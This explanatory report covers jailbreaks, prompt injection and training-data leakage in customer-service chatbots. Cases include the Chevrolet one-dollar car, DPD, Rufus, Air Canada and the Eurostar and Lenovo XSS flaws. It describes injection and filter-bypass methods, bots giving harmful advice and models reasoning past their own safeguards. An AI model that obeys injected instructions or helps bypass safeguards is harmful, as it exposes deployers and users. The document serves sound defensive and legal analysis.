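# Jailbreaks and training-data leakage in customer-facing language models

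## What the two exposures are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment, or "token", is likely to come next. Companies now deploy these models to the public to answer questions, sort complaints and, in at least one bank, make payments. The company that deploys a model (the "deployer") usually buys it from the company that trained it (the "provider"). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot designed by one company and powered by another company's system.

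Two exposures come with the model itself. Users can write prompts that get it to break its rules, which is a jailbreak, and it can output text from the data used to train it, which is training-data leakage. Both can happen through the same text box every customer uses, with or without an attacker, and neither requires breaking into a server or stealing a password.

### From message to reply

The model is only one part of the system behind that box. Two banks have described their systems in some detail. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers about suspicious transactions and sends them to the right team. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant of Ryt Bank in Malaysia, which lets customers transfer money by asking in a chat.

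The input filter, a separate program or model, checks each message first and may block it. NatWest uses a commercial filter from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to screen for harmful and manipulative content. The bank adds its own controls that stop requests for unauthorised products, questions about internal processes and messages in languages other than English. Atreya and colleagues report that the input filters detected prompt injection and hate speech with over 98% accuracy. That figure comes from the bank's own test set, which mixes attacks with harmless messages, so it does not show what share of attacks got through. It also does not cover someone who rephrases a failed attack and tries again.

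The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the deployer places before the user's first message. NatWest's instructions have four parts: the agent's role, its standards of behaviour, the order in which it should ask questions, and a list of prohibitions. They are written in ordinary prose and enter the model as text, just as the customer's message does.

Many systems then add retrieved documents, as Ryt Bank's assistant does when a customer asks about the bank's services. If someone asks about saving favourite payees and then adds "How many can I save?", the software first rewrites the second question so that it makes sense on its own. It converts the rewritten question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches a store of help texts for close matches, ranks them, and gives the best ones to the model along with the question. The bank can change an answer by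 editing a help text, without any retraining.

The model receives all this as one long text and generates a continuation, which an output filter then checks. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a blocked input produces a preset message instead of an answer, and the filter evaluates the model's response only if the input passes. Streaming is one practical weakness, because the customer sees the answer while the model is still producing it. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, a software vendor's documentation, warns that a filter can stop a streamed reply partway but cannot recall the text already sent.

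The last part is the connected tools, which let the model's output trigger actions. When a Ryt Bank customer asks for a transfer, the model extracts the recipient's name, bank and account or identity number, along with the amount and the reference. A validator checks these against banking rules. The bank's back-end software then checks the balance, the transaction limits and the money-laundering rules, and the customer must choose to approve, decline or edit the payment. Malaysian rules require a second proof of identity for payments above 250 ringgit. So even if the model misreads a request or is manipulated, it cannot send money on its own. Not every deployer builds its tools this way, and the damage a successful attack can do depends heavily on this last part.

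### Why a refusal is not a lock

A provider trains a model in stages. In the first, pre-training, it runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, most of them from the internet, and adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. The weights are numbers that set how strongly the model's internal connections act on one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. The base model can reproduce some of its training texts, even though it does not store them as files.

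A deployer may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Ryt Bank's developers used roughly 100,000 anonymised examples, with the typos and mixed languages of Malaysian banking chats, to train the component that sorts customers' requests. NatWest chose to use prompts without any training, partly to reduce the risk to its data. This choice affects leakage because text used for fine-tuning can end up in the model's weights.

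Refusal training uses the same methods to make the model likely to refuse where the provider wants it to. The provider shows the model examples of requests it should decline, or has people compare possible replies and rewards the model for the kinds of replies they prefer.

A model's refusal is a continuation that training has made likely for certain kinds of text, and other wording can make it less likely. An access rule in a bank's database, by contrast, returns nothing if the customer doesn't own the account, however the customer words the request. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, sorts manual jailbreaks by two causes. In one, the request takes a form that refusal training did not cover but that the model can still handle, such as an unusual language. In the other, two trained tendencies conflict, and the tendency to follow a user's instructions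 outweighs the tendency to refuse.

Later training can also weaken refusals unintentionally. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after harmless training in reasoning, models became more compliant and reasoned their way past their own safeguards, with no adversarial prompt. A small amount of safety training largely undid the effect, but a deployer who fine-tunes a model still cannot assume that the refusals the provider tested remain in place.

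The system prompt is no more secure. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this weakness with an old website flaw that let text typed into a form run as a database command. Programmers fixed that flaw by making databases treat such input as data, not commands. Language models have no equivalent, because they handle instructions and data alike as text from which to predict the next token. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises deployers to limit what an attacker can make the system do.

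### Jailbreak, injection, memorisation, extraction

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its provider or deployer has set it to refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "a prompt crafted to bypass" a model's safeguards. Suppose a furniture shop has told its assistant to discuss only furniture. The assistant refuses to help a pupil with algebra homework, but gives the answer when the pupil presents the request as role-play. This harms nobody, but the same kind of technique might work on a rule that matters more.

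Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although the deployer did not intend it as one. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model follows it. The candidate never had access to the system and did not have to overcome a refusal. Prompt injection can overlap with jailbreaking, as when a customer types new instructions that override the furniture shop's rule.

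Not everyone uses the terms this strictly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's definition covers any input, even a legitimate user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. By that definition, most jailbreaks are also prompt injections.

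Memorisation is when a model stores particular training texts in its weights, and extraction is getting the model to output them word for word or nearly so. For example, a nursery rhyme may appear many times in the training data. If the model gives the rhyme's second line a far higher probability than comparable lines from outside the training data, it has memorised the rhyme. A user who types the first line and gets the second has extracted it. Training-data leakage includes extraction as well as cases where the model outputs training data without anyone trying to make it do so.

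Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a model may have memorized a text even if no prompt reliably extracts it. A failed attempt to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat text as memorised when it came from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both sets at the same rate because it was copying from the prompt. They also tested a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model may well have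 memorised the Gretzky line, but the method's success can't show that it did.

### Four things that people call a leak

When a company learns that its chatbot "leaked", it needs to know where the text came from, because the repair differs completely.

Leaked text may have come from the model's weights. This is training-data leakage in the strict sense, and it is the hardest kind to undo because there is no record to delete. NIST describes two forms of "unlearning". Exact methods retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved state, which is expensive. Approximate methods adjust the weights to remove the influence of particular records, but they offer weaker guarantees, and researchers have recovered data that these methods were supposed to have removed.

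The leaked text may instead have come from the model's current input: a retrieved file, an earlier part of the conversation, or another customer's record that the software fetched by mistake. NIST notes that users can sometimes get database rows or document passages in full just by asking, even when the deployer meant the model only to summarise them. The deployer can prevent much of this by placing only records that the customer has a right to see in the input. David C relays a similar rule of thumb for injected text, which is that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

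The system prompt also sits in the input, but it belongs to the deployer, not the customer. In research cited by NIST, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and data set. A leak like the one from Eurostar's website assistant in 2025 may embarrass the deployer or help an attacker plan. It does serious harm mainly when the prompt contains something that should never have been there. According to the security company Akamai, OWASP's 2026 list widened its category for system-prompt leaks into "Hidden Context Exposure". The broader label is reasonable from an attacker's point of view, but an investigator still has to find out whose text leaked.

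The fourth kind is an ordinary breach of stored chats and doesn't involve the model. 302.ai, a service from a Hong Kong company, gives customers access to many providers' models through one account. In August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that one of the service's cloud storage buckets was open to the public. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files totaling 22.72 terabytes. Most of the data was images, video and audio, but it also included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts, the replies and timestamps. Some logs contained birth dates, contact details and home addresses.

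The logs included conversations from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known maker of sex dolls. Customers presumably thought they were writing to the manufacturer, but their messages went to a middleman, whose storage bucket was exposed. Cybernews found the bucket on August 2, notified the company on August 11 and saw that it was closed on September 8. It has no evidence that criminals took the data. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* lists what remains unknown, including how long the files had been open before August and whether anyone else had copied them. TechRadar calls the company's response prompt, though four weeks passed between the notice and the observed closure.

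An independent researcher found a similar fault in Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports that the researcher could reach roughly 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because the app's publisher had misconfigured its database. Testing the model would not have revealed either fault, but an ordinary check of who can open the storage would have.

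### How the exposures differ

| | Jailbreak | Training-data leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossed | The line between what the model can do and what provider or deployer allows | The line between the training data and the public |
| Who bears the harm | The deployer, and anyone hurt by what the model then says or does | The people or authors whose text comes out, who may never have used the chatbot |
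| Who can repair it | The provider, by further training; the deployer, with filters and limits on tools | Mainly the provider, by retraining; the deployer, if its own fine-tuning put the text there. Either can filter outputs |
| How one would notice | Odd exchanges in the logs, failed tool calls, or a customer who publishes the conversation | A match between an output and the training text, or a person who recognises their own words |

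A deployer that rents its model can detect jailbreaks more easily than training-data leaks. It wrote its chatbot's rules, so it can check its logs for replies that break them. David C recommends recording the model's full input and output, along with its use of tools, for this purpose. A leaked paragraph may look like any other fluent answer, and someone has to compare it with the training data to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that providers disclose limited and inconsistent information about that data.

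## Shop and service bots that were talked off script, 2023–2026

The best-known jailbreaks of customer-facing chatbots were pranks by customers at a car dealership, a parcel firm and the world's largest online shop. The customers mostly published the results themselves.

### A car for one dollar

In late 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at electric cars on the website of the dealership Chevrolet of Watsonville when a chat window labeled "powered by ChatGPT" opened. White wanted to see how general the bot was, so he asked it to write a computer program, and it did. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White posted the exchange on the social network Mastodon, someone copied the screenshots to X a few hours later, and strangers began competing to make the bot act against the dealer's interests.

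The developer Chris Bakke produced the most famous exchange. According to VentureBeat, Bakke first told the bot to end every answer by calling it a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. Bakke then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which had a list price starting at $58,195, and the bot accepted. White had only asked for something off topic, but Bakke gave the bot a new standing instruction, which makes the exchange a prompt injection as well as a jailbreak.

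Fullpath, a software company, supplied the bot. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers were using its chatbots. Fullpath learned of the trouble from an automatic alert about unusual traffic and from a post on X that an employee noticed. It shut down the bot on the Watsonville site. VentureBeat reports similar incidents at other dealerships that used the same product.

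In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath said that its bot had thwarted every one of more than 3,000 attempts that weekend and had never shared dealership data. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the screenshots, or with Horwitz's remark to Business Insider that anyone who wants a chatbot to do silly tricks can get it to. It may be true if Fullpath counted only attempts to obtain data. Business Insider's reporter did see some of the logs, in which the bot often rejected silly requests and insisted on talking about cars.

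Both accounts can be largely right. Suppose ten of the 3,000 attempts worked. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that break the rules) would be about 0.3%, but people on three social networks would still have been mocking the dealership by Monday.

### DPD and the update

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel firm DPD, could get no useful answer from its chatbot and asked it for poetry instead. The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* reports that the chatbot wrote a haiku about how useless DPD was and swore at Beauchamp. More than a million people viewed screenshots of the exchange. International Business Times' *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears* quotes a longer poem that ends with DPD being shut down and everyone rejoicing.

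DPD confirmed that the exchange was real and switched off the AI part of the chat. It said that this part had run successfully for a number of years and that an error had occurred after a system update. If so, routine maintenance introduced the fault, long after any test DPD might have run at launch. If a deployer tests only once, the results may no longer apply after its supplier changes the model, the system prompt or the filter.

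### Rufus and the free model

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, reaches far more people. Amazon says it built the system for hundreds of millions of users, with a router that chooses among Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model based on its store data, depending on the kind of question. Amazon has since combined Rufus with its Alexa+ assistant as Alexa for Shopping.

In late 2025, Reddit users worked out that Amazon's shopping bot, Rufus, used Claude. According to Fast Company, they claimed that Amazon relied on a simple keyword filter to block general questions and that they could argue the bot out of its role as a shop assistant. On March 6, 2026, a post on X recommended Amazon's customer support as a way to use Claude for free. It showed Rufus answering a question about robot sensors with a correct formula.

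*Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports mixed results from the site's own tests. Rufus explained the difference between two processor designs at the first attempt. It began to answer a question about whether the AI bubble would burst and then broke off, as would be expected if an output filter were acting on a streamed reply. The other attempts failed. The processor answer is weaker evidence than the headline suggests because, as a reader pointed out under the article, shopping assistants are meant to compare products. The testers also couldn't tell which model had answered. With a router choosing the model, someone who believes they are getting Claude for free may be getting a cheaper model.

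Fast Company describes researchers who found worse failures. In one test, Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing, then gave a detailed list of places to get dangerous chemicals. In another, it suggested ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. The first test shows that a bot can be too strict and too loose in the same conversation, so frequent refusals don't mean it is safe.

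### Screenshots of things that probably never happened

In March 2026 a viral post claimed that Pepper, the customer-service bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write software for anyone who asked. A spokesperson, Sally Evans, told the trade publication CIO that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not code. Posts on LinkedIn and Instagram then told people to stop paying $20 a month for Claude because McDonald's assistant was free. A summary by the chatbot Grok on X's trending page presented the story as fact, with 1.6 million views. Fast Company, which covered both stories, noticed that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that McDonald's believed the images were fraudulent.

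Chipotle's denial is stronger than McDonald's. It comes from a named employee and includes a technical claim that would be embarrassing if false. The McDonald's denial comes from an unnamed person describing an investigation that nobody outside has seen, and any company in that position would want the story to be untrue. Still, one recycled picture is weaker evidence than either denial. Restaurant chains are also often the subject of made-up stories. Restaurant Business' *For restaurants, 'fake news' is becoming a real problem* describes a false post about Chipotle's chief executive that users reshared 12,000 times in February.

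A count of jailbreaks based on screenshots will include forgeries, possibly the same one many times, and will miss every user who got what they wanted and told nobody. Trying to reproduce the exchange is of limited help because vendors fix publicised faults quickly. When The Autopian tested Fullpath's bots about a day after the Watsonville posts, the bots refused everything unrelated to cars, and The Autopian acknowledged that it could not prove the screenshots were genuine.

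A reasonable rule is to count an incident only when something besides the screenshot supports it. DPD confirmed its case. The vendor of the Watsonville bot shut it down and let a reporter read logs. Partial results from Tom's Hardware and the researchers' tests support the Rufus case, though many of the Reddit claims remain unconfirmed. The McDonald's and Chipotle stories have no such support and should be counted as hoaxes.

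### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case that did not involve a prank, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered whether a company must stand by what its chatbot says.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices offered after a death in the family. The bot answered that a traveller who had already flown could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the site which said that the policy did not cover claims made after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction on November 17, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but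 Air Canada still did not pay.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and counted the chatbot among them. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that it makes no difference whether a statement comes from a fixed page or a bot. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found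 the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the bot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also cited the terms of its tariff but did not supply the relevant text.

The tribunal calculated that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48. It awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02.

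Air Canada's chatbot may have been an older system repeating an answer that an employee had written. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. People often cite the case as one about a language model that made up a policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents it that way, and Fast Company wrongly places the chat in early 2024, when the decision came out. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the type of system, which is part of why it applies so easily to newer ones.

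### Would it protect someone who tricked the bot?

Unlike Moffatt, who asked an honest question and believed the answer, Bakke got the bot to repeat what he had told it to say. He would fail the fourth step of the tribunal's test, since nobody can reasonably rely on a promise they have just dictated. The fifth step would also be a problem, because he had lost nothing. Business Insider's reporter remarked at the time that the one-dollar deal was not legally binding, which is probably right, although it was a journalist's view and not a ruling.

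A customer might instead argue that the chat formed a contract. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) compares a chatbot to a vending machine, because a company can make a contract through either one, though neither is itself a party. Whether the company is bound again depends on what customers reasonably understand, in this case whether the company has authorised the bot to make deals. A customer who tricked the bot would struggle to argue that they reasonably believed it had.

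Anastasia Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small British business whose chatbot reportedly invented a discount for a customer. The only source is an unverified Reddit post from February 2026. According to the post, the customer spent an hour talking the bot up to 80% off, then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The bot had no authority to give discounts, and the shop's system rejected the discount code it had produced. The customer paid a deposit anyway and typed the code into the comments box. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

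Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business is bound by what it led customers to reasonably believe its agent could do, whatever its private instructions were. The business chose the bot and can supervise it, while the customer can't see which promises the business has approved. This argument is persuasive when a customer asks for a discount and gets 10%. It is much less persuasive when the customer gets 80% after an hour of pressure, because most people would suspect that something had gone wrong. A court could use the customer's messages to judge whether they reasonably believed the offer was authorized.

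On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which published the judgment. Aesthetify's chatbot had told a user that the company's two directors, doctors with a public following as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had any specialist qualification. Aesthetify said that the bot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that the material it drew on did not contain the error.

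The court still held Aesthetify responsible, because it regarded the bot as a technical means that the company used to speak to customers and could control. As evidence of that control, the court cited the changes Aesthetify made after the complaint. The company had added an instruction to the prompt and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist, and the false answers stopped. The court said this fix was easy, so the company could reasonably have made it before launch. It also rejected the idea that customers know to check what chatbots tell them, and thought that many trust a machine more than a person. The court banned the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 for the association's warning letter.

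The judges said they did not have to decide whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with slanted questions, because the questions in this case were neutral. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June 2026, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Two weeks later a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable for false statements about companies in the AI-written summaries above its search results, because it considered them Google's own content. The companies harmed by the text had no part in prompting it. If a user tricked a bot into making false statements about a third party, the user's conduct would not obviously weaken that party's claim.

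In the United States, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision as of June. California's AB 316 (2025) bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but still lets them bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, as a company whose bot had been manipulated would do. DLA Piper also suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for chatbot statements. Strict liability describes Hamm better than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care but said little about what reasonable care would require.

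### What the deployer actually loses

The most direct loss comes from people using a paid model for free, because the deployer pays its provider for every answer, including the robotics homework. Fast Company quotes the security company Lasso on the processing costs of off-topic questions to Rufus but gives no sum. The article ends by suggesting that such bots may end up costing more than human staff, but gives no figures to support this.

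Embarrassment is the most visible loss and the hardest to price. A rude poem by DPD's chatbot drew a million views but led to no reported claim for damages.

Disputed chatbot promises have cost money, mostly in cases where nobody tricked the bot. In 2026 "Quinn", a chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto, offered Zach Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for a used car. The Drive reports that he did not know Quinn was a chatbot. A salesperson withdrew the offer. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that the dealer honoured it after the broadcaster CBC got in touch, and that the dealer blamed the bot's mistake on a human employee's miscommunication. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* describes a less obvious obligation: a customer may use the chat to dispute a charge, which can trigger a legal process with a deadline, and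 the bot may never pass the message on.

Harmful advice given under the company's name could be the most serious of the four. Testers deliberately trying to provoke bad answers got Rufus to list places to get chemicals, but ordinary questions can also produce harmful advice. According to Nieman Lab, New York City's chatbot for small businesses told reporters in 2024 that employers could take their workers' tips, which is illegal.

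There is a good case that these incidents were minor. Air Canada paid C$812.02. Fullpath reported no leak of dealership data, and Horwitz said that most people use the bot to ask about brake lights and service appointments. Deployers could switch the bots off within days. The largest sum in dispute, the BMW offer, involved no manipulation, so even perfect resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented it. A company with a limited budget might do better to check that its bot gives correct prices and policies than to prevent users from getting it to write rude poems.

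These losses stayed small because the bots could only talk. The British shop's 80% discount failed at the checkout, where ordinary software did not recognise the code. Had the owner connected the bot to the system that issues codes, the customer might have received the goods before anyone noticed. Some service bots already appear to be involved in refunds. Daily Dot reports a customer's account that Chipotle's bot, Pepper, told him his refund would arrive in one to three days. He had asked in the normal way, and the story doesn't show whether the bot decided on the refund or only reported it.

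Fullpath counted 3,000 attempts in one weekend, when users stood to gain only a screenshot. If one attempt in a hundred had produced a $50 refund, the dealer would have lost $1,500. Users also share tricks, and a working method posted on X would bring more attempts and a higher success rate. This argument is based on how the systems are built, and the public cases do not yet include a well-documented loss of this kind.

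The refund software itself has to confirm that the order exists, that the customer paid for it and has not already been refunded, and that the amount is below a set limit. With those checks, a jailbroken bot can issue only refunds that the company's rules already allow. A booking system can likewise apply the fare rules before it changes a flight. Asking the customer to approve each payment, as Ryt Bank does, would not help here, because a customer who has tricked a bot into a refund will approve it.

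## Eurostar's website assistant, 2025

Ross Donald, head of core penetration testing at the British security company Pen Test Partners, was planning a train trip from London when he tried the chatbot on Eurostar's website. Pen Test Partners attacks its clients' systems to find their flaws. Eurostar had not hired the company, but its published vulnerability disclosure programme invited outsiders to report security flaws and set rules for how they could look for them. Donald found four weaknesses. Pen Test Partners made them public on December 22, 2025, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Willing (2025) quotes Donald's account at length in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*.

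Only the disclosure of the system prompt came from the model. The other flaws were in the website and the server behind it, and a tester who knew nothing about language models could have found them.

### What the filter left unchecked

Donald first noticed the filter because the bot refused every forbidden question, including how it was, with exactly the same message. Cybersecurity Italia's *Quando si sfrutta un chatbot aziendale per sferrare attacchi cyber* reports that this pointed to a programmed filter. A model that refuses on its own usually varies its wording.

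Each time a customer wrote a message, the browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server, because a language model needs the earlier messages to follow the thread. A message that had passed the filter could carry a cryptographic signature, a code that the server can verify and a user cannot forge. However, the server checked only the newest message's signature, so a user could alter earlier messages in their own browser and send the model text that the filter had never examined.

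The fault lay entirely in the website. The filter may have correctly classified every message it checked, and a model with stronger refusal training would still have received the unchecked text. Web testers routinely change the data a browser sends to see whether the server detects the change, and one such test would have exposed the gap. Eurostar could close it by checking every signature, or by storing the conversation on its own server and accepting only the newest message from the browser.

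After bypassing the filter, Donald used prompt injection to make the model reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. This weakness was in the model itself, which cannot reliably keep part of its input secret. An ordinary review could not have ruled it out, but a reviewer could have read the prompt before launch and asked what would happen if a customer saw it. The name it gave is less reliable than the prompt, since models sometimes output the wrong name.

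### Code in the chat window

Eurostar had told its model to write answers in HTML, the language of web pages, so that they could include links to help articles. The website inserted those answers into the page unchanged. HTML can also carry scripts, small programs that the browser runs, so a user who could steer the model's answer could put a script into the chat window. Donald tried only harmless examples, but he warned that an attacker could use the flaw to place malicious code or a fake link inside what looked like an answer from Eurostar.

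This is cross-site scripting (XSS), which is much older than chatbots. The website was at fault because it trusted the model's output. It should have displayed the answers as plain text or removed everything except a few permitted elements, such as links to its own help pages. Testers have long checked for XSS wherever a site displays visitors' input, but they may skip a chatbot's answers because these seem to be the company's own words, even though the visitor strongly influences them.

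The last weakness was in the IDs that Eurostar's system gave each conversation and message, which were meant to be long random strings. mldangelo notes in *Eurostar chatbot analysis* that the server also accepted values such as "1" and "hello", so it evidently did not require IDs that it had issued itself. Donald thought this could lead to a more serious attack, though he did not test it. If the server stored conversations and reloaded them by ID, one user might plant a script that ran in another user's chat.

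This too was a fault in the website. The usual test is to open sessions as two test customers and try to reach one customer's conversation from the other's session. The server should tie each ID to a session and reject any request that doesn't match. Even without that check, an attacker would have trouble guessing a genuine random ID. The attack Donald described therefore depended on details of storage and replay that nobody outside Eurostar has confirmed.

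### What was reachable

Donald obtained the system prompt and the model's name, and he could change what appeared in his own chat window. He did not obtain any other customer's data. A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that the chatbot had no access to other systems, no sensitive customer data was at risk, and all data was protected by a customer login.

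That is a good answer about bookings and accounts but a less complete one about the conversations, because people may type a name or booking number into a public chatbot without logging in. Pen Test Partners did not try to open other users' conversations, so its test does not show whether anyone could have. TechRadar's headline, *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, is more accurate than City AM's, though even "almost" goes further than the evidence.

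The developer mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool that tests language models by attacking them, objects to calling most of these findings vulnerabilities, a term mldangelo reserves for flaws that cross a security boundary and have been shown to cause harm. Getting past Eurostar's filter let a user steer a help bot that had no tools and no private data. The HTML flaw was the one clear web bug, but the script ran only in the browser of the person who had planted it. This variant is known as self-XSS, and the bug-reporting platform HackerOne normally does not accept it. The unverified IDs might have exposed other users, but Donald had not shown this, and trying to would have gone beyond the permitted testing.

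Donald wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious", and the objection is mostly right about severity, though it slightly undervalues the filter. Anyone who could send unchecked text to Eurostar's model could have used it for their own purposes at Eurostar's expense, as shoppers tried to do with Amazon's Rufus. The stronger reason to take the findings seriously is that very similar mistakes had already had more serious consequences at another company.

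### Lenovo's Lena

Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (August 2025) described a flaw in Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers used a single message of about 400 characters to get Lena to produce an answer containing code. Lenovo's server saved the answer in the chat history without removing the code, which then ran whenever someone opened the conversation.

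The code sent that person's session cookies to a server the researchers controlled. A website gives a browser a session cookie after login so the user does not have to enter a password on every page. Someone who copies the cookie can often pass as that user until the session ends.

If a customer asked Lena for a human agent, the code would run again in the Lenovo employee's browser when the employee opened the chat. Cybernews warned that an attacker could use the agent's cookie to get into the support platform without a password, and potentially into other customers' current and past chats. It reported no theft of customer data. The researchers also thought they might be able to run commands on Lenovo's systems, but they did not try.

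The cookies were in the users' browsers, and the model never had them. It only wrote the code that collected them, although Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, describes the chatbot as giving away secrets. Better refusal training might have stopped this particular message, but the reliable fix was to stop browsers from running anything the model wrote.

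Lena had the same basic flaw as Eurostar's bot, but its chat was also stored and read by a person. mldangelo lists code running in a support agent's console among the things that would have made the Eurostar findings a real vulnerability. If Eurostar's staff had opened customers' chats in a similar console, the harmless script in Donald's window could have become an attack on the staff.

Cybernews recommends cleaning a chatbot's answers before storing them and again before displaying them. It also recommends a content security policy, which limits the sources a browser may load scripts and images from. This gives some protection if the cleaning misses something. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw, fixed it and thanked the researchers.

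Willing mentions a related case from earlier in 2025, in which researchers tricked a bot belonging to Yellow.ai, a chatbot supplier, into producing malicious code. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had fixed a high-priority flaw in ChatGPT. A malicious shared link could run code in a signed-in user's session and read private conversations. At Eurostar, this kind of harm to other users remained hypothetical.

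A chatbot's output can also do damage outside the browser. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti who earned more than $50,000 in rewards by testing customer-service chatbots over a few weekends. Many of these bots offer to email the customer a transcript. Some did not properly check who was asking, so De Ceukelaire could make them send a deceptive message to somebody else from the company's trusted address. Removing code from the text would not have helped, because the deception was in the wording. The software has to restrict who can receive such an email and what it may contain.

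### When a revealed system prompt matters

Willing considers the disclosure of Eurostar's prompt a risk, because the prompt shows how the bot decides what to say and could help someone plan a later attack. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in July 2026 that techniques for making its model Claude reveal the system prompt "are not cybersecurity risks", that it does not intend to prevent them, and that it publishes its prompts itself. xAI also publishes the prompts for its chatbot Grok.

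The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because whether disclosing a prompt does harm depends on what the prompt contains. Anthropic knows that the public will read its prompts and can write them accordingly, while a shop or railway may have written its prompt assuming that no customer would see it.

Instructions to be polite, answer in the customer's language and discuss only train travel are of almost no use to an attacker. A user can work out most of them by talking to the bot for ten minutes. mldangelo argues that knowing Eurostar's prompt gave nobody any ability they didn't already have.

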